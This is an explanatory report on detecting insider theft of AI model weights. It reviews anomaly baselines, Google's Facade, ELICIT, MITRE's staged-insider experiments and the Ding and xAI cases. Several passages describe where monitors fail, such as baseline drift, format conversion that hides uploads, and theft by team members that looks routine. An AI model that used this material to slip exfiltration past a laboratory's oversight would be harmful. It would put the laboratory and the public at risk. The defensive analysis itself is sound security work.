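With base 2, an increase of 1 in the logarithm means that the volume doubled. Suppose a researcher typically writes 20 GB a day, with a standard deviation of one doubling, so most days fall between 10 and 40 GB. The security team investigates any score above 3, which here means more than 160 GB. One day the researcher caches activations for 100,000 tokens from the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier, which takes about 330 GB. That is 4.0 doublings above 20 GB, so this harmless dump sets off an alarm. A stolen 4-bit copy of the same model, at 500 GB, would score 4.6. A threshold between the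 two would be unreliable, since a slightly longer text would push the activations past it.

If the researcher keeps doing this, a real theft becomes harder to detect. Suppose they cache the same amount on 5 of the next 20 working days, the other 15 days look like before, and the detector recalculates the baseline from those 20 days. The typical volume rises to about 40 GB and the standard deviation nearly doubles, so the stolen 4-bit copy would now score only 1.9. The laboratory could reduce both false alarms from honest work and missed thefts by keeping separate baselines for weights and activations, which it can usually distinguish by file names and array shapes.

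A new project changes which files a researcher opens, a deadline changes their hours, and a training failure can make them read ten old checkpoints in an evening. New staff have no past sessions, so the laboratory has to either wait before scoring them or use someone else's baseline.

### An own-history detector in three companies

*Insider-threat detection* (Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2022) describes how University of Oxford researchers tried this approach on employees at three multinational companies, an IT services firm (company A) and two energy companies (B and C). Their tool, CITD, learned each user's habits over 30 or 60 days from daily counts such as files accessed and emails sent. It then raised a medium-severity alert when a day's activity was one to three standard deviations from normal, and a high-severity alert beyond three. It also raised alerts when a user's pattern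 of alerts was unusual or when a user broke a fixed rule.

The table shows how many alerts the profiles generated. The last column is simple division.

| Company | Users profiled | Learning period | Alerts per day | Alerts per 1,000 users per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,330 | 30 days | 356 | 82 |
| B | 19,786 | 60 days | 3,713 | 188 |
| B, only alerts designed for its own scenarios | 19,786 | 60 days | 378 | 19 |
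| C | 33,542 | 30 days | 2,350 | 70 |

These numbers are higher than they would be in normal use because Erola and colleagues tried many alert types to see which ones worked. They consider around 300 alerts a day reasonable for a company with more than 20,000 employees. The same rate at a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would be about 15 a day.

At all three companies, high-severity alerts outnumbered medium-severity ones by more than two to one. If human activity followed a bell curve, days beyond three standard deviations would be over 100 times rarer than days between one and three. Extreme days are evidently far more common than a bell curve predicts, so the number of standard deviations is a poor measure of how unusual a day is. The same caution applies to the volume score above. A laboratory should set its threshold by counting how often honest researchers exceed it.

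Company A knew of no insider cases, so its analysts reviewed the alerts that looked most serious. A fixed rule had flagged ten employees for decrypting more than 10,000 files. The employee who had decrypted the most was copying files to different hard drives for legitimate reasons. The analysts judged the other nine to be false alarms too, because nobody had handled sensitive files. They had not noticed this activity before, and it worried them until they investigated. A format conversion can also look like this kind of harmless bulk copying. The employee with the widest variety of alerts was a recent hire whose logs showed a long inactive period, then sudden activity. The analysts could not explain the gap or tell whether the behaviour was malicious.

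At company B, staff had acted out eight insider scenarios based on attacks they had seen before. The tool found the only one it could have detected. For the other seven, either the company had not supplied the relevant data or the incident fell within the learning period. The staged insider it caught produced five high-severity alerts on one day, and no other user produced more than two. A detector that learns from a period containing a theft may treat the theft as normal, so a laboratory should check the learning period for problems before relying on it.

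Thresholds also didn't transfer between companies. Erola and colleagues tried higher limits on email at company C than at company A and still got far more violations, apparently because C's employees sent more and larger emails. Working hours were unreliable at company C too, since the recorded time could be that of a server in another part of the world. A laboratory that rents clusters on several continents could easily misread server times in the same way and conclude that someone had been copying checkpoints at night. Privacy concerns prevented C's analysts from commenting on individual alerts, so the trial there provides little evidence of accuracy.

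### Colleagues who do similar work

A peer baseline compares a researcher with people in the same role or team over the same period. It handles deadlines better than a baseline built from the researcher's own history, because the whole team's activity rises before a launch and no one stands out. It also works for new staff from their first day. It can catch someone whose work has drifted from the team's, such as the only member of a data-cleaning group who has started reading finished checkpoints.

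Whether someone's behaviour looks unusual depends on which peers they are compared with. Maloof and Stephens (2007), in *elicit*, give an example from a company's printers. Over six weeks, employees printed about 34,000 documents, 95% of them on their own floor. Only 25 went to a printer four floors away, and five people from one department printed 22 of those. The reason was unclear, though the printer may have been in a lab they used. These five people look odd compared with the whole company but fairly ordinary compared with their own department.

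Some researchers have no comparable peers. An engineer who converts checkpoints for the whole laboratory will look unusual beside any group, every week. Peer baselines also require a reliable record of who does what, which laboratories may not have. None of the three companies in the Oxford trials kept a structured list of positions that the trial team could use, so the team put everyone in a single role and found nothing useful.

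### ELICIT's 76 detectors

Maloof and Stephens built ELICIT, a research prototype, at MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, and Georgetown University. It compared users with their own past behaviour and with their peers, to catch people who stay within their permissions but take material unrelated to their duties. The researchers placed sensors on a large company's internal network for 284 days and turned 16 TB of traffic into 91 million events, such as reading, writing, searching and printing, from more than 3,900 users. For privacy reasons they didn't record traffic to or from the internet, so ELICIT could detect people collecting documents but not sending them out over the internet.

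Linking events to people was a major difficulty. Only 14.7% of the events came with a login that identified the user, and another 2.3% had a weaker clue, such as an email sender's address. The researchers inferred the rest where they could from what the same computer had done shortly before and after, and accepted a name only when two different methods agreed. On a sample of 100 events, their answers matched those of two network engineers in 99 cases. Even so, 28.6% of all events remained unnamed, and 82% of these came from 25 machines running automated processes. Laboratory clusters also run many automated jobs, so a baseline of researchers' behavior will be incomplete unless the logs record who launched each job.

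Event counts were also misleading, since one command that searched a shared disk could generate a huge number of events. Maloof and Stephens therefore grouped rapid bursts of file events. A laboratory would have to do something similar for a conversion script that opens a thousand checkpoint files in a few minutes.

ELICIT then ran 76 detectors over the events. One counted the documents a user opened in their busiest 15 minutes and raised an alert if that number was very unlikely given the user's own history. Another counted documents taken from the public folders of people outside the user's social network, which the system built from departments, projects and emails. Three experts who had worked on real insider cases helped choose the thresholds.

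The detectors fed a Bayesian network, a model that combines pieces of evidence into one probability. Its top node represented whether the user was a malicious insider, and the nodes below represented 76 suspicious activities, each linked to one detector. The experts estimated how likely each activity was for a malicious insider and for an honest user. ELICIT entered only the detectors that raised an alert as evidence, and the calculation amounts to multiplying their likelihood ratios, as in the earlier example with three signals.

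Signals that often occur together in honest work can make the combined score too high. Maloof and Stephens mention that a task force formed in a crisis might search, browse and print at odd hours, all for the same innocent reason. On an average day, their system, ELICIT, gave 23 of 1,548 users a probability above 50% of being a malicious insider. The true number was presumably close to zero, so the scores were far too high to read as probabilities, though they could still be useful for ranking people.

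The ranking worked well in the test. A separate team staged thefts based on public cases, such as that of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow. Two of the eight attempts were excluded because a wrong network setting had sent the traffic around the sensors. In the remaining six, ELICIT flagged the insider on 16 of the 19 days they were active. On 15 of those days, the insider ranked first or second among all users, so a security team could have caught the insider on most active days by reviewing two people a day instead of 23.

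Real thieves would probably be harder to find than the testers, who kept their ordinary work separate from the staged theft and so left the malicious periods unusually free of normal activity. Ben Salem and colleagues also criticize the test for using short scenarios, since real spies have spied for years or even decades.

Two of the three missed days came from a scenario where an employee took aviation software from an internal repository. The sensors recorded the activity, but Maloof and Stephens had designed their detectors around documents and had none for that server. The insider ranked 149th and 238th on those days. Laboratories could miss checkpoint theft in the same way, because checkpoints, like software, usually sit in repositories and shared storage that a detector built for documents may not cover.

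People in non-technical administrative jobs made up 10% of users but accounted for 39% of false alarms, so they were nearly six times as likely as other employees to cause one. They worked with many departments and handled a lot of documents, which is the behaviour ELICIT was designed to detect. At an AI laboratory, the equivalent would probably be the engineers who maintain storage and convert checkpoints for other teams.

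### The people who usually use the files

A third kind of baseline records who normally opens each file. It can catch a small theft, because one unusual access may be enough to flag it. It can also work for researchers who have no history of their own. It has more trouble with new collaborations, since someone who joins another team to help with a failed run will look out of place until the logs record the connection.

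Google's Facade is the most detailed published example. For each access, it checks whether the person resembles the people who use that resource, which could be a document, a database table or an internal web service. It represents the resource by its past users, giving more weight to frequent ones. It does not use the resource's contents or whether the person viewed, shared or ran it.

Facade describes each person mainly by the people they meet with, exchange code reviews with, or share a manager or budget group with. Small meetings count for more than large ones. It also uses their general job type and how long they have worked at the company, but the model never learns a baseline for a named individual. When someone changes teams, their description changes with their meetings and code reviews, and the engineers don't need to retrain the model.

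Two neural networks turn these descriptions into lists of numbers, one for the person and one for the resource. Facade compares the lists using cosine distance, which is small when they point in similar directions. Access looks normal when the distance is small and suspicious when it is large.

Google had very few known insider attacks to learn from, so Kantchelian and colleagues trained the networks on ordinary activity alone. They treated every access in a year of logs as innocent, then created suspicious examples by mismatching people and resources. If Alice opened a hardware design and Bob opened a payroll table, then Alice paired with the payroll table becomes a suspicious example, and so does Bob paired with the design. They trained the networks to tell real pairs from mismatched ones, using ten mismatched pairs for every real one. Some mismatched pairs are plausible, since Alice and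 Bob may be on the same team, but the method works despite these errors.

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, this training makes Facade rank accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(person and resource together) ÷ (P(person) × P(resource))

Here P(person) is the share of all accesses made by people with that description, and P(resource) is the share that go to resources with that description. A lower lift makes an access more suspicious. The proof works because real pairs appear in the training data as often as they occur in practice, while mismatched pairs appear as often as they would by chance. The best score the networks can give any combination is the ratio of the first frequency to the second, which is the lift.

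Suppose a company logs a million accesses. Researchers who train large models make 10,000 of them, and 1,000 of the million are to a directory of checkpoints. If people opened files at random, those researchers would make 10 of the 1,000 checkpoint accesses. If they actually made 900, the lift is 90. Recruiters made 20,000 of the million accesses, so they would make 20 of the checkpoint accesses at random. If they made only one, the lift is 0.05, and Facade should rank that access as highly suspicious. Neither a rarely used file nor a person with an unusual job is suspicious in itself, which matters at a laboratory, where much legitimate work is rare.

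A low-lift access can still have an ordinary explanation, such as a team starting a new project together. Facade discards a suspicious event if another person with similar colleagues did something similar at around the same time. This assumes that insiders usually act alone. In Google's test, the filter cut false positives for requests to internal services by a factor of more than 20 at the strictest settings. It nearly halved them for database tables and made no noticeable difference for documents. The filter would probably help clear an evaluation team that started work on a new model in the same week, but it would not help a lone researcher investigating a bug.

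Finally, Facade scores each person on their past seven days of activity. It groups similar events, takes the most suspicious event in each group, and adds up those events' scores, so a thousand nearly identical requests from one script count about as much as one, while different kinds of odd behavior raise the total. Simpler methods, such as adding every event or taking the average, needed far more audits to find the same number of attackers.

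### How Facade performed in Google's test

The fifteen volunteers in Google's test left 980 events that investigators could tie to the staged attacks. Of these, 325 came from the AI research scenario, and 260 of those were requests to internal services, where Facade was less successful than with documents or tables.

If analysts had reviewed the most suspicious 1 in 100,000 events, they would have found four attack events, all from a different scenario, one about an unreleased hardware product. Reviewing 1 in 10,000 would have found events from three of the four scenarios, but analysts would have had to check thousands of events a day. Kantchelian and colleagues found this too much work, and scoring by person was the practical alternative. As described earlier, ten audits a day would have found three or four of the fifteen volunteers.

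A smaller laboratory could audit a larger share of its staff, since ten audits a day would cover 1% of 1,000 people but cover less than 0.01% of Google's workforce. However, it would have only a small fraction of the about 10 billion deduplicated events that Facade learned from, and nobody has published a test of the method at that size.

At the strict settings that matter, a model trained on data that ended a year before the staged attacks worked about as well as a newer one. This is encouraging for a laboratory whose projects change every few months. Kantchelian and colleagues also put the attack events into the training data, labeled as normal. Facade still found attacks when the data contained up to four copies of each event, but did worse than chance with 256. An unnoticed past theft should therefore do little damage to the baseline unless it went on for a long time.

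Google has since released an open-source version of the detector, which Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo (2025) presented in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*. They reported the same false-positive rates as the paper, and the talk's summary doesn't mention a new test with staged attackers. The release includes the code but not Google's trained model or data, so a laboratory would have to train its own model. Evidence from real companies remains scarce, and newer detectors, such as the one in *Mask-Based Window-Level Insider Threat Detection for Campaign Discovery* (Cain, 2026), still rely on the synthetic CERT data.

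### When the thief works on the model

Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade's main limitation is that it misses theft that looks like everyday work. Google relies on other defenses against rogue employees who take files relevant to their own job. This is probably the most important case for weight theft, because the researchers who train a model have the easiest access to its weights.

If a researcher on the training team stole a copy of the model they had been working on for months, Facade would rank the theft among the most normal events at the company. The people who have used the checkpoints before are the researcher and their teammates, and the researcher meets and exchanges code reviews with those same teammates. The two descriptions match closely, so the lift is high. A lower threshold wouldn't help, because the security team would have to investigate nearly every other event first.

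Facade also leaves out much of the information that might reveal weight theft. It keeps one access per person per resource in each two-hour period, so briefly reading a checkpoint and copying all of it look the same. It doesn't record where the data went. This may be reasonable for confidential documents, where reading can be most of the harm. But weight theft does harm when a copy leaves the laboratory, and a researcher can legitimately read the same weights hundreds of times.

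Checkpoints are also difficult for Facade, which needs a stable identifier for each resource to build a history of its users. A training run may save a new checkpoint every few hours, and every conversion creates another. Facade also ignores the first access to any resource, since there are no earlier users to compare with. A laboratory could treat all the checkpoints from one run, and every copy made from them, as a single resource if it records which run each copy came from. Terminal commands are harder to handle, and Kantchelian and colleagues leave open how to identify them. The current design also doesn't cover service accounts and AI agents, which have no meetings or managers.

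This kind of baseline is still useful against people outside the team, including an intruder who has hijacked the account of someone in another department. But access controls should already keep most of them away from the weights. The baseline helps most where permissions are broader than the work requires, which Maloof and Stephens think is hard to avoid in a large, changing organization. At a laboratory that already limits the weights to a few dozen people, it would help little, because most of the remaining suspects would be people whose access looks normal.

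Applying the same method to destinations might be more promising. Facade can work with any log that shows who used what and when, so a laboratory could treat each storage address as a resource and describe it by the people who have sent data there before. A transfer to the team's usual evaluation cluster would then look normal, and one to an address that only an unrelated team uses would look suspicious. No one has published a test of this, and the method would need at least one change. Facade ignores first accesses, so it would discard a transfer to an address that nobody at the laboratory had used before, which might be a newly rented cluster or the researcher's personal cloud account. The laboratory would need a separate rule for new addresses, such as having someone confirm who owns each one before any weights go there.

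## Choosing signals: what experiments with staged insiders found

A researcher who steals the model they work on may do the same things they would do for their job, with only the intent being different. To learn whether intent leaves a trace in session records, a study has to compare people who do the same task for honest and dishonest reasons. Real cases rarely allow this. Ben Salem and Stolfo's *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies* cites a 2010 survey of 523 security executives and law enforcement officials, whose organizations had handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. Even a well-documented theft comes without a matching record of someone doing the same task honestly.

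MITRE ran experiments with staged insiders in 2008, 2018 and 2021. MITRE's *Our Approach* explains why such experiments need an honest comparison group. Its behavioral scientists call a behavior that recurs across known thieves a characteristic, and they promote it to an indicator only if it is distinctly less common in the rest of the workforce. Employees who send data to a competitor do many of the same things as employees who send files to a client, so a detector built only from known cases overwhelms its operators with false positives. MITRE's participants handled ordinary corporate information, so a laboratory has to work out which results would also hold for checkpoints.

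### The first experiment

*Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009) reports that MITRE's work on ELICIT prompted the first study. *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) describes how the researchers recruited 61 MITRE employees from administrative, technical and managerial jobs and randomly gave each an honest or a malicious role. In both roles, the person had fallen on hard times. In the malicious role, the person could get a better-paid job elsewhere by bringing inside information about a sensitive contract. In the honest role, the person researched a topic for a high-profile internal team and would earn a promotion and a raise for excellent work.

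Participants had 10 hours over 7 days to search the company intranet and the internet on a monitored laptop, and they handed in their findings on a CD. The researchers told them that the study was testing software against keystroke logging, so that they could consent to monitoring without knowing its purpose. Asking the control group not to behave maliciously would have revealed what the study was about. The proctor didn't know the hypotheses either, which made the study double-blind. The researchers later excluded a few people who had guessed the purpose or had not completed the task properly.

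Malicious participants ran more searches, downloaded as many documents as they could find, and handed over most of them whole, an approach Caputo and colleagues call "grab and go". Honest participants collected less and spent time organizing and condensing what they found. On average, malicious participants delivered 375 MB and honest ones 69 MB. Malicious participants also split the work into more sessions, with more logons and logoffs, and more often reached information by indirect routes. The researchers interpreted both habits as attempts to avoid monitoring.

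Malicious participants delivered 5.4 times as much data as honest ones on average, but the value of this signal depends on how much people vary within each group, and the published summary gives only the averages. If volumes in both groups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling, a threshold that flags 2% of honest people would catch about 65% of malicious ones, a likelihood ratio of about 33. With a standard deviation of two doublings, the same threshold would catch only 20%, a ratio of 10. If the prior odds of theft are 1 to 50,000 in any person-week, even a ratio of 33 raises them only to about 1 to 1,500.

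The gap may also come from what each role required, since a new employer wants the documents and an internal team wants an answer to its question. Intent also determined what counted as good work, though Caputo and colleagues consider the scenarios otherwise identical. A thief whose buyer wanted a short briefing might condense the material too, and an honest employee who had to archive a project would take everything.

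### Employees on a live network

In 2018, MITRE had 150 employees search for and collect sensitive information on a live corporate network, without removing it. In 2021, another 150, working remotely because of the pandemic, did the same and also sent the information out. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes three groups. Honest participants sent the material off the network as if this were part of their everyday work for a government customer. Malicious participants had a nearly identical scenario, except that the recipient was a competitor. The third group had the malicious scenario and was made up of people with deep expertise in attacking and defending computer systems.

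Sensors recorded activity on the network and on each participant's computer during the task and in the weeks immediately before and after it, producing more than 10 TB of data. The researchers could therefore compare each person's activity during the task with their ordinary work. They could not do this in the first experiment because participants refused to have monitoring software on their own laptops. The researchers also interviewed participants about their decisions.

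In 2023 MITRE analyzed the data again and, from the interviews, identified 24 techniques for removing data and 76 for avoiding discovery or blame. Many of these broke no rules. According to MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), many of the removal techniques were visible in the logs but hard to distinguish from honest use. MITRE concluded that detecting removal on its own is unlikely to achieve much for the effort, and that security teams should concentrate on riskier activity earlier, when people are searching for and collecting material. The researchers also combined the data from 2018 and 2021, which covered 8,626 different activities. Malicious employees searched and collected differently from honest ones with the same task, and most indicators worked for both remote and on-site staff.

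An earlier MITRE web page, *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Exfiltration*, lists 13 removal techniques. The 2026 update, *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Evasion*, adds 11 removal sub-techniques and the 76 evasion techniques, which fall into 14 types. Since 13 and 11 make 24, the update seems to reorganize removal techniques that MITRE had already counted. On both pages, MITRE describes matching the interviews to the logs as still under way, so five years after the experiment it hasn't settled which log events best reveal removal. MITRE (2026) also plans to release guidance on alert thresholds, meant to reduce false positives.

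### How strong a signal a small experiment can establish

MITRE's *Malicious Insiders’ Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* describes its indicators from a 150-person experiment as "statistically significant" and ready for trial in working security programs. (UAM is user activity monitoring, software that records what people do on their computers.) Significance means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference between the groups, but a significant signal can still be weak. Suppose 20% of 75 honest participants and 40% of 75 malicious participants show some activity. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, yet the activity is only twice as likely in the malicious group, a likelihood ratio of 2. Raising prior odds of 1 to 50,000 above even would take 16 independent signals of that strength.

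An experiment of this size also can't establish a very strong signal. If none of the 75 honest participants shows an activity, the true rate among honest people could still be as high as 4%, by the rule of three. Even if every malicious participant shows it, the data support a likelihood ratio of only about 25. A laboratory can avoid this limit by measuring the honest rate in its own logs and using the experiment only to estimate how often thieves show the signal.

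MITRE has published few of the signals. It gives the indicators and the list of techniques free to people who run insider-risk programs, if they ask. The team explains in MITRE's *Media & Publications* that it keeps most of its work unpublished because of its sponsors' sensitivities and to avoid helping adversaries. That seems reasonable for a list of ways to evade detection, but it prevents most outside researchers from checking the results.

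### Working hours, sequences and combinations

MITRE advises against treating working hours as a warning sign unless the pattern is egregious. Managing time is one of its 14 types of evasion, so a thief may deliberately keep normal hours. The signal is probably even weaker in checkpoint work. If honest researchers handle checkpoints late at night in 20% of weeks, the likelihood ratio of late-night work can't exceed 5, even if every thief works at night.

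MITRE also tested whether the order of activities helps. The researchers generated 5,957,005 sequences from 8,000 activities they had previously identified as risk indicators, but only 13 sequences looked potentially useful for identifying malicious participants. With nearly six million candidates and at most a few hundred people, some sequences would probably look useful by chance, so the 13 need testing on new participants. The analysis may also have missed useful sequences, since few exact sequences would occur often enough to test.

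MITRE's conclusion that the order of steps adds little probably holds for checkpoints, because the software largely determines that order for honest engineers and thieves alike.

MITRE recommends looking for risky activities that occur in combination, in any order, but says more research is needed on how close together in time they should be. The length of the time window greatly affects the number of false alarms. Suppose each of three independent signals appears in 2% of honest weeks, as in the earlier example. The table shows how many of 1,000 honest researchers would show all three within windows of different lengths.

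| Window | Chance that an honest researcher shows a given signal | Honest researchers with all three, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2% | 0.008 |
| 4 weeks | 8% | 0.5 |
| 12 weeks | 22% | 10 |
| 26 weeks | 41% | 68 |

A one-week window would miss a thief who spreads the work over three months. But widening it to 12 weeks would put about ten innocent researchers under suspicion at any time. The real number could be higher, since the same job often produces several signals.

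### Anomaly detection at MITRE and at Google

After the 2021 experiment, MITRE concluded that anomaly detection did not help find insider risk. It concluded the same about data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing files for sensitive material, and about frameworks designed for outside attackers. Kantchelian and colleagues are more positive about anomaly detection, since Facade found some of the staged attackers in Google's test.

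MITRE's public summary has a one-line verdict, without error rates or the names of the tools it tried. Google published detailed results, but it was testing its own system. MITRE also has some stake in the question, because it develops indicators for its sponsors and partners with DTEX Systems, which sells monitoring software.

Much of the disagreement may come from how the tests were designed. MITRE's honest participants carried out the same search and transfer as the malicious ones, so a detector of unusual behavior would tend to flag both groups or neither. Google's test had no group with an honest reason to look for the same material. It therefore shows that Facade can find people looking in unexpected places, but not how well it can tell a thief from an honest colleague on an unfamiliar assignment.

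Kantchelian and colleagues share some of MITRE's doubts. They reject methods based on volume, because these catch only egregious thefts after the fact. They found that many of the staged attack events, such as searching the company directory for people who worked on a target project, were too ordinary to stand out. They run Facade alongside rule-based detection.

For weight theft, MITRE's verdict matters most for researchers who already work on the model, the group that Facade also misses.

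### An independent test with a coworker's computer

In *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection*, Ben Salem and Stolfo of Columbia University also varied intent and kept the setting the same. They randomly assigned 60 computer science students to three scenarios in which a coworker goes to lunch and leaves a computer logged in. In the malicious scenario, participants had 15 minutes to find anything they could use for financial gain. In the honest one, their own hard drive had failed and they needed to finish an urgent project. In the third, they had no particular reason to touch the computer.

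Ben Salem and Stolfo found that malicious intent had a significant effect on how people searched. They built profiles of normal searching from 18 students whose own computers they had monitored for about four days each. Their detector caught all the masqueraders with a false-positive rate of 1.1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 90. That is much better than the command profiles described earlier, but if the prior odds were 1 to 50,000, an alert would raise them only to about 1 to 550.

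The result supports MITRE's view that intent shows in how people search, but the detector relies on the thief not knowing the victim's files. That condition fits a hijacked account better than a researcher stealing their own team's model. MITRE's *Our Approach* treats hijacked accounts as a separate problem, because outsiders who use them don't look like real employees in monitoring data.

Participants in both the MITRE and Columbia experiments were playing a role. Ben Salem and Stolfo defend this by citing the Milgram experiment, in which people followed an authority's instructions even against their own values. That is some evidence that volunteers will follow instructions to act as thieves, but it doesn't show that they behave like someone who has chosen to steal and could go to prison. A real thief might be more careful than a volunteer, or more hurried, so it's hard to say which way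 the results are skewed.

Ben Salem and Stolfo also recruited from a single department so that participants would have similar skills. This makes the effect of intent easier to see, but honest staff at a laboratory will vary more in skill than these participants did.

### What carries over to checkpoints

The difference in volume probably doesn't carry over to weight theft. It arose because honest participants could condense what they read. Running a model requires all of its weights, so honest researchers also read the whole model every time they evaluate or convert it.

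The number of sessions is unlikely to help distinguish theft from debugging either. Researchers reconnect to clusters many times a day, and a single command can copy a complete checkpoint, so a thief doesn't need extra sessions. Several of MITRE's evasion types, including converting, storing and transferring content, are also routine in checkpoint work.

The closest equivalent to condensing documents may be what happens to a checkpoint after someone copies it. An honest copy usually feeds an evaluation or a comparison, while a stolen one may sit unused inside the laboratory or disappear after the transfer. A laboratory could count the copies that no job ever reads. But researchers abandon ideas and jobs fail, so some honest copies also go unread. If 30% do, the likelihood ratio for an unread copy can't exceed about 3. This signal would also need testing with staged thefts.

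MITRE's findings on search and collection should apply best to the documents around a model. Someone who plans to use the weights elsewhere may also want the training code, the data recipe and notes on how to run the model, and may collect them in the "grab and go" style. Someone from another team would also have to find out which checkpoint is final and where it is stored. A member of the training team may already know this and have the code open every day, so the record may contain no search stage. MITRE's advice to concentrate on what happens before removal is therefore least useful for detecting theft by the people with the easiest access.

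For weights, a laboratory should probably pay more attention to removal than MITRE recommends. MITRE found honest and malicious transfers hard to tell apart because many office workers send files to customers, but far fewer researchers need to send a complete model outside the laboratory. If 80% of thefts involve sending a complete copy to an address the laboratory hasn't approved, and honest researchers do the same in only 0.1% of weeks, the likelihood ratio is 800. That raises prior odds of 1 to 50,000 to about 1 to 60. The ratio depends heavily on the laboratory's rules. If researchers can rent outside machines as they please and send complete copies to unapproved addresses in 2% of weeks, it falls to 40 and the odds to about 1 to 1,250.

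Most of MITRE's indicators required data from the employee's own computer and were not visible on the network. At an AI laboratory, a researcher's laptop may show little more than a terminal window because the work happens on remote machines, so the equivalent data would come from the cluster's login machines and notebook servers. MITRE also warns that collecting more data doesn't alone improve detection, and advises security teams to collect only what they need to make decisions. A laboratory could sensibly choose a few signals first and then check that its logs capture them.

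### Repeating the experiment with checkpoint engineers

A laboratory that has its checkpoint engineers stage thefts, as suggested earlier, could add an honest group for comparison. Both groups would convert a decoy model, quantize it and send it outside the laboratory, the honest group for an approved external evaluator and the malicious group for a competitor. MITRE's method for developing threat scenarios from the insights of ordinary frontline employees could help make the malicious role realistic.

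The main difficulty would be recruiting enough people. Ben Salem and Stolfo consider a power of about 0.8 reasonable for experiments on human behavior, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At the usual 5% significance level, detecting a signal that appears in 40% of malicious and 20% of honest participants would take about 80 people in each group. If those rates were 80% and 20%, about a dozen in each group would be enough. Few laboratories could spare 160 engineers who work with weights, but a smaller experiment could still find the strong signals, which are the most useful.

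The cover story would also be harder to keep up than in 2008, because engineers on the same team talk to each other. A laboratory could run all the sessions within a few days, then question participants and exclude those who had guessed the purpose, as Caputo and colleagues did.

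## Checking the signals against real theft cases

Court cases show what real employees did, or what their employers accuse them of doing. Unlike an experiment, they have no comparison group of honest employees, but they can show which records exposed someone and how long that took.

Three recent cases at AI companies concern Linwei Ding at Google, Xuechen Li at xAI and an unnamed former OpenAI employee. A jury convicted Ding, while the claims about the other two are allegations by their former employers. None of the three is an established theft of a frontier model's weights. Ding took documents about chips and data-center software, the OpenAI files concern a hardware device, and xAI describes what Li allegedly took only in general terms. Someone may still have stolen weights, since a laboratory that lost some might not have noticed or might have kept quiet.

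### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, run efficiently in its data centers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) accuses him of uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. Soon after the alleged uploads began, a Chinese startup offered him a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded a company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing AI data centers. Prosecutors said he changed the format of the files before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

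Prosecutors revised their count of the files he took from more than 500 in the 2024 indictment to more than 1,000 in a 2025 U.S. Department of Justice announcement of the revised charges. Spread evenly over the 346 days, that is about one and a half to three files a day, so a daily limit on volume would probably not have caught him.

Google first questioned Ding after detecting that he had uploaded more files to a second personal account on December 2, 2023. On December 8, he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He also signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted every copy of Google's non-public information. He didn't mention the earlier uploads or his Chinese companies. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on December 26 he resigned.

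The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports from the trial that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did this after signing the affidavit. The files were already in his personal account, so the download may have left no trace in the records that Google's security team normally checks.

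On December 29 Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing a month earlier. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also found camera footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at his building's entrance on days when he was in China. According to The Wire China, Google passed its findings to the FBI within days. Agents searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

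Ding's explanation in December was plausible. People keep copies of their work for a performance review or a dispute with a manager, and most who give that explanation are probably telling the truth, even though they have broken a rule. But Google could have tested it. It logged employees' transfers to outside storage services, so searching his past uploads might have revealed the earlier files on December 8 instead of three weeks later. An investigator could also have asked who wrote the files, because someone collecting evidence of their own work has little use for a colleague's designs.

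It is not public whether Facade, Google's detector of unusual access, ever flagged Ding. The documents he stole were related to his job, and Facade tends to miss that kind of theft.

At trial, his lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets because Google had not protected them well. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports their claim that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. His lawyers also said that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government.

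In August, the judge overturned Linwei Ding's espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that he knew or intended, when he copied the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026; Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The trade-secret convictions stand. On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

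The split verdict is consistent with a limit of session records. Google's logs could show what Ding copied and when, but not why. Evidence of his motives had to come from elsewhere, such as his pitches to investors and an application to a Chinese talent program, and even that did not convince the judge that he had committed espionage.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li joined xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train Grok and had access to components across the company's technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of copying confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25, 2025. That day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

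xAI lists model weights among its trade secrets, but its account of the copying doesn't mention them. It refers to "cutting-edge AI technologies" that could save a competitor years of work. The description is too vague to tell whether Li took code, documents or something larger.

xAI says it found the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software that detects and prevents exfiltration. That was 17 days after the copying and 10 days after Li's last day. When he left, Li signed a certificate that he had returned all company material, and xAI says it relied on his word. Google had similarly relied on Ding's affidavit. A signed statement may help in court later, but a thief can sign one too.

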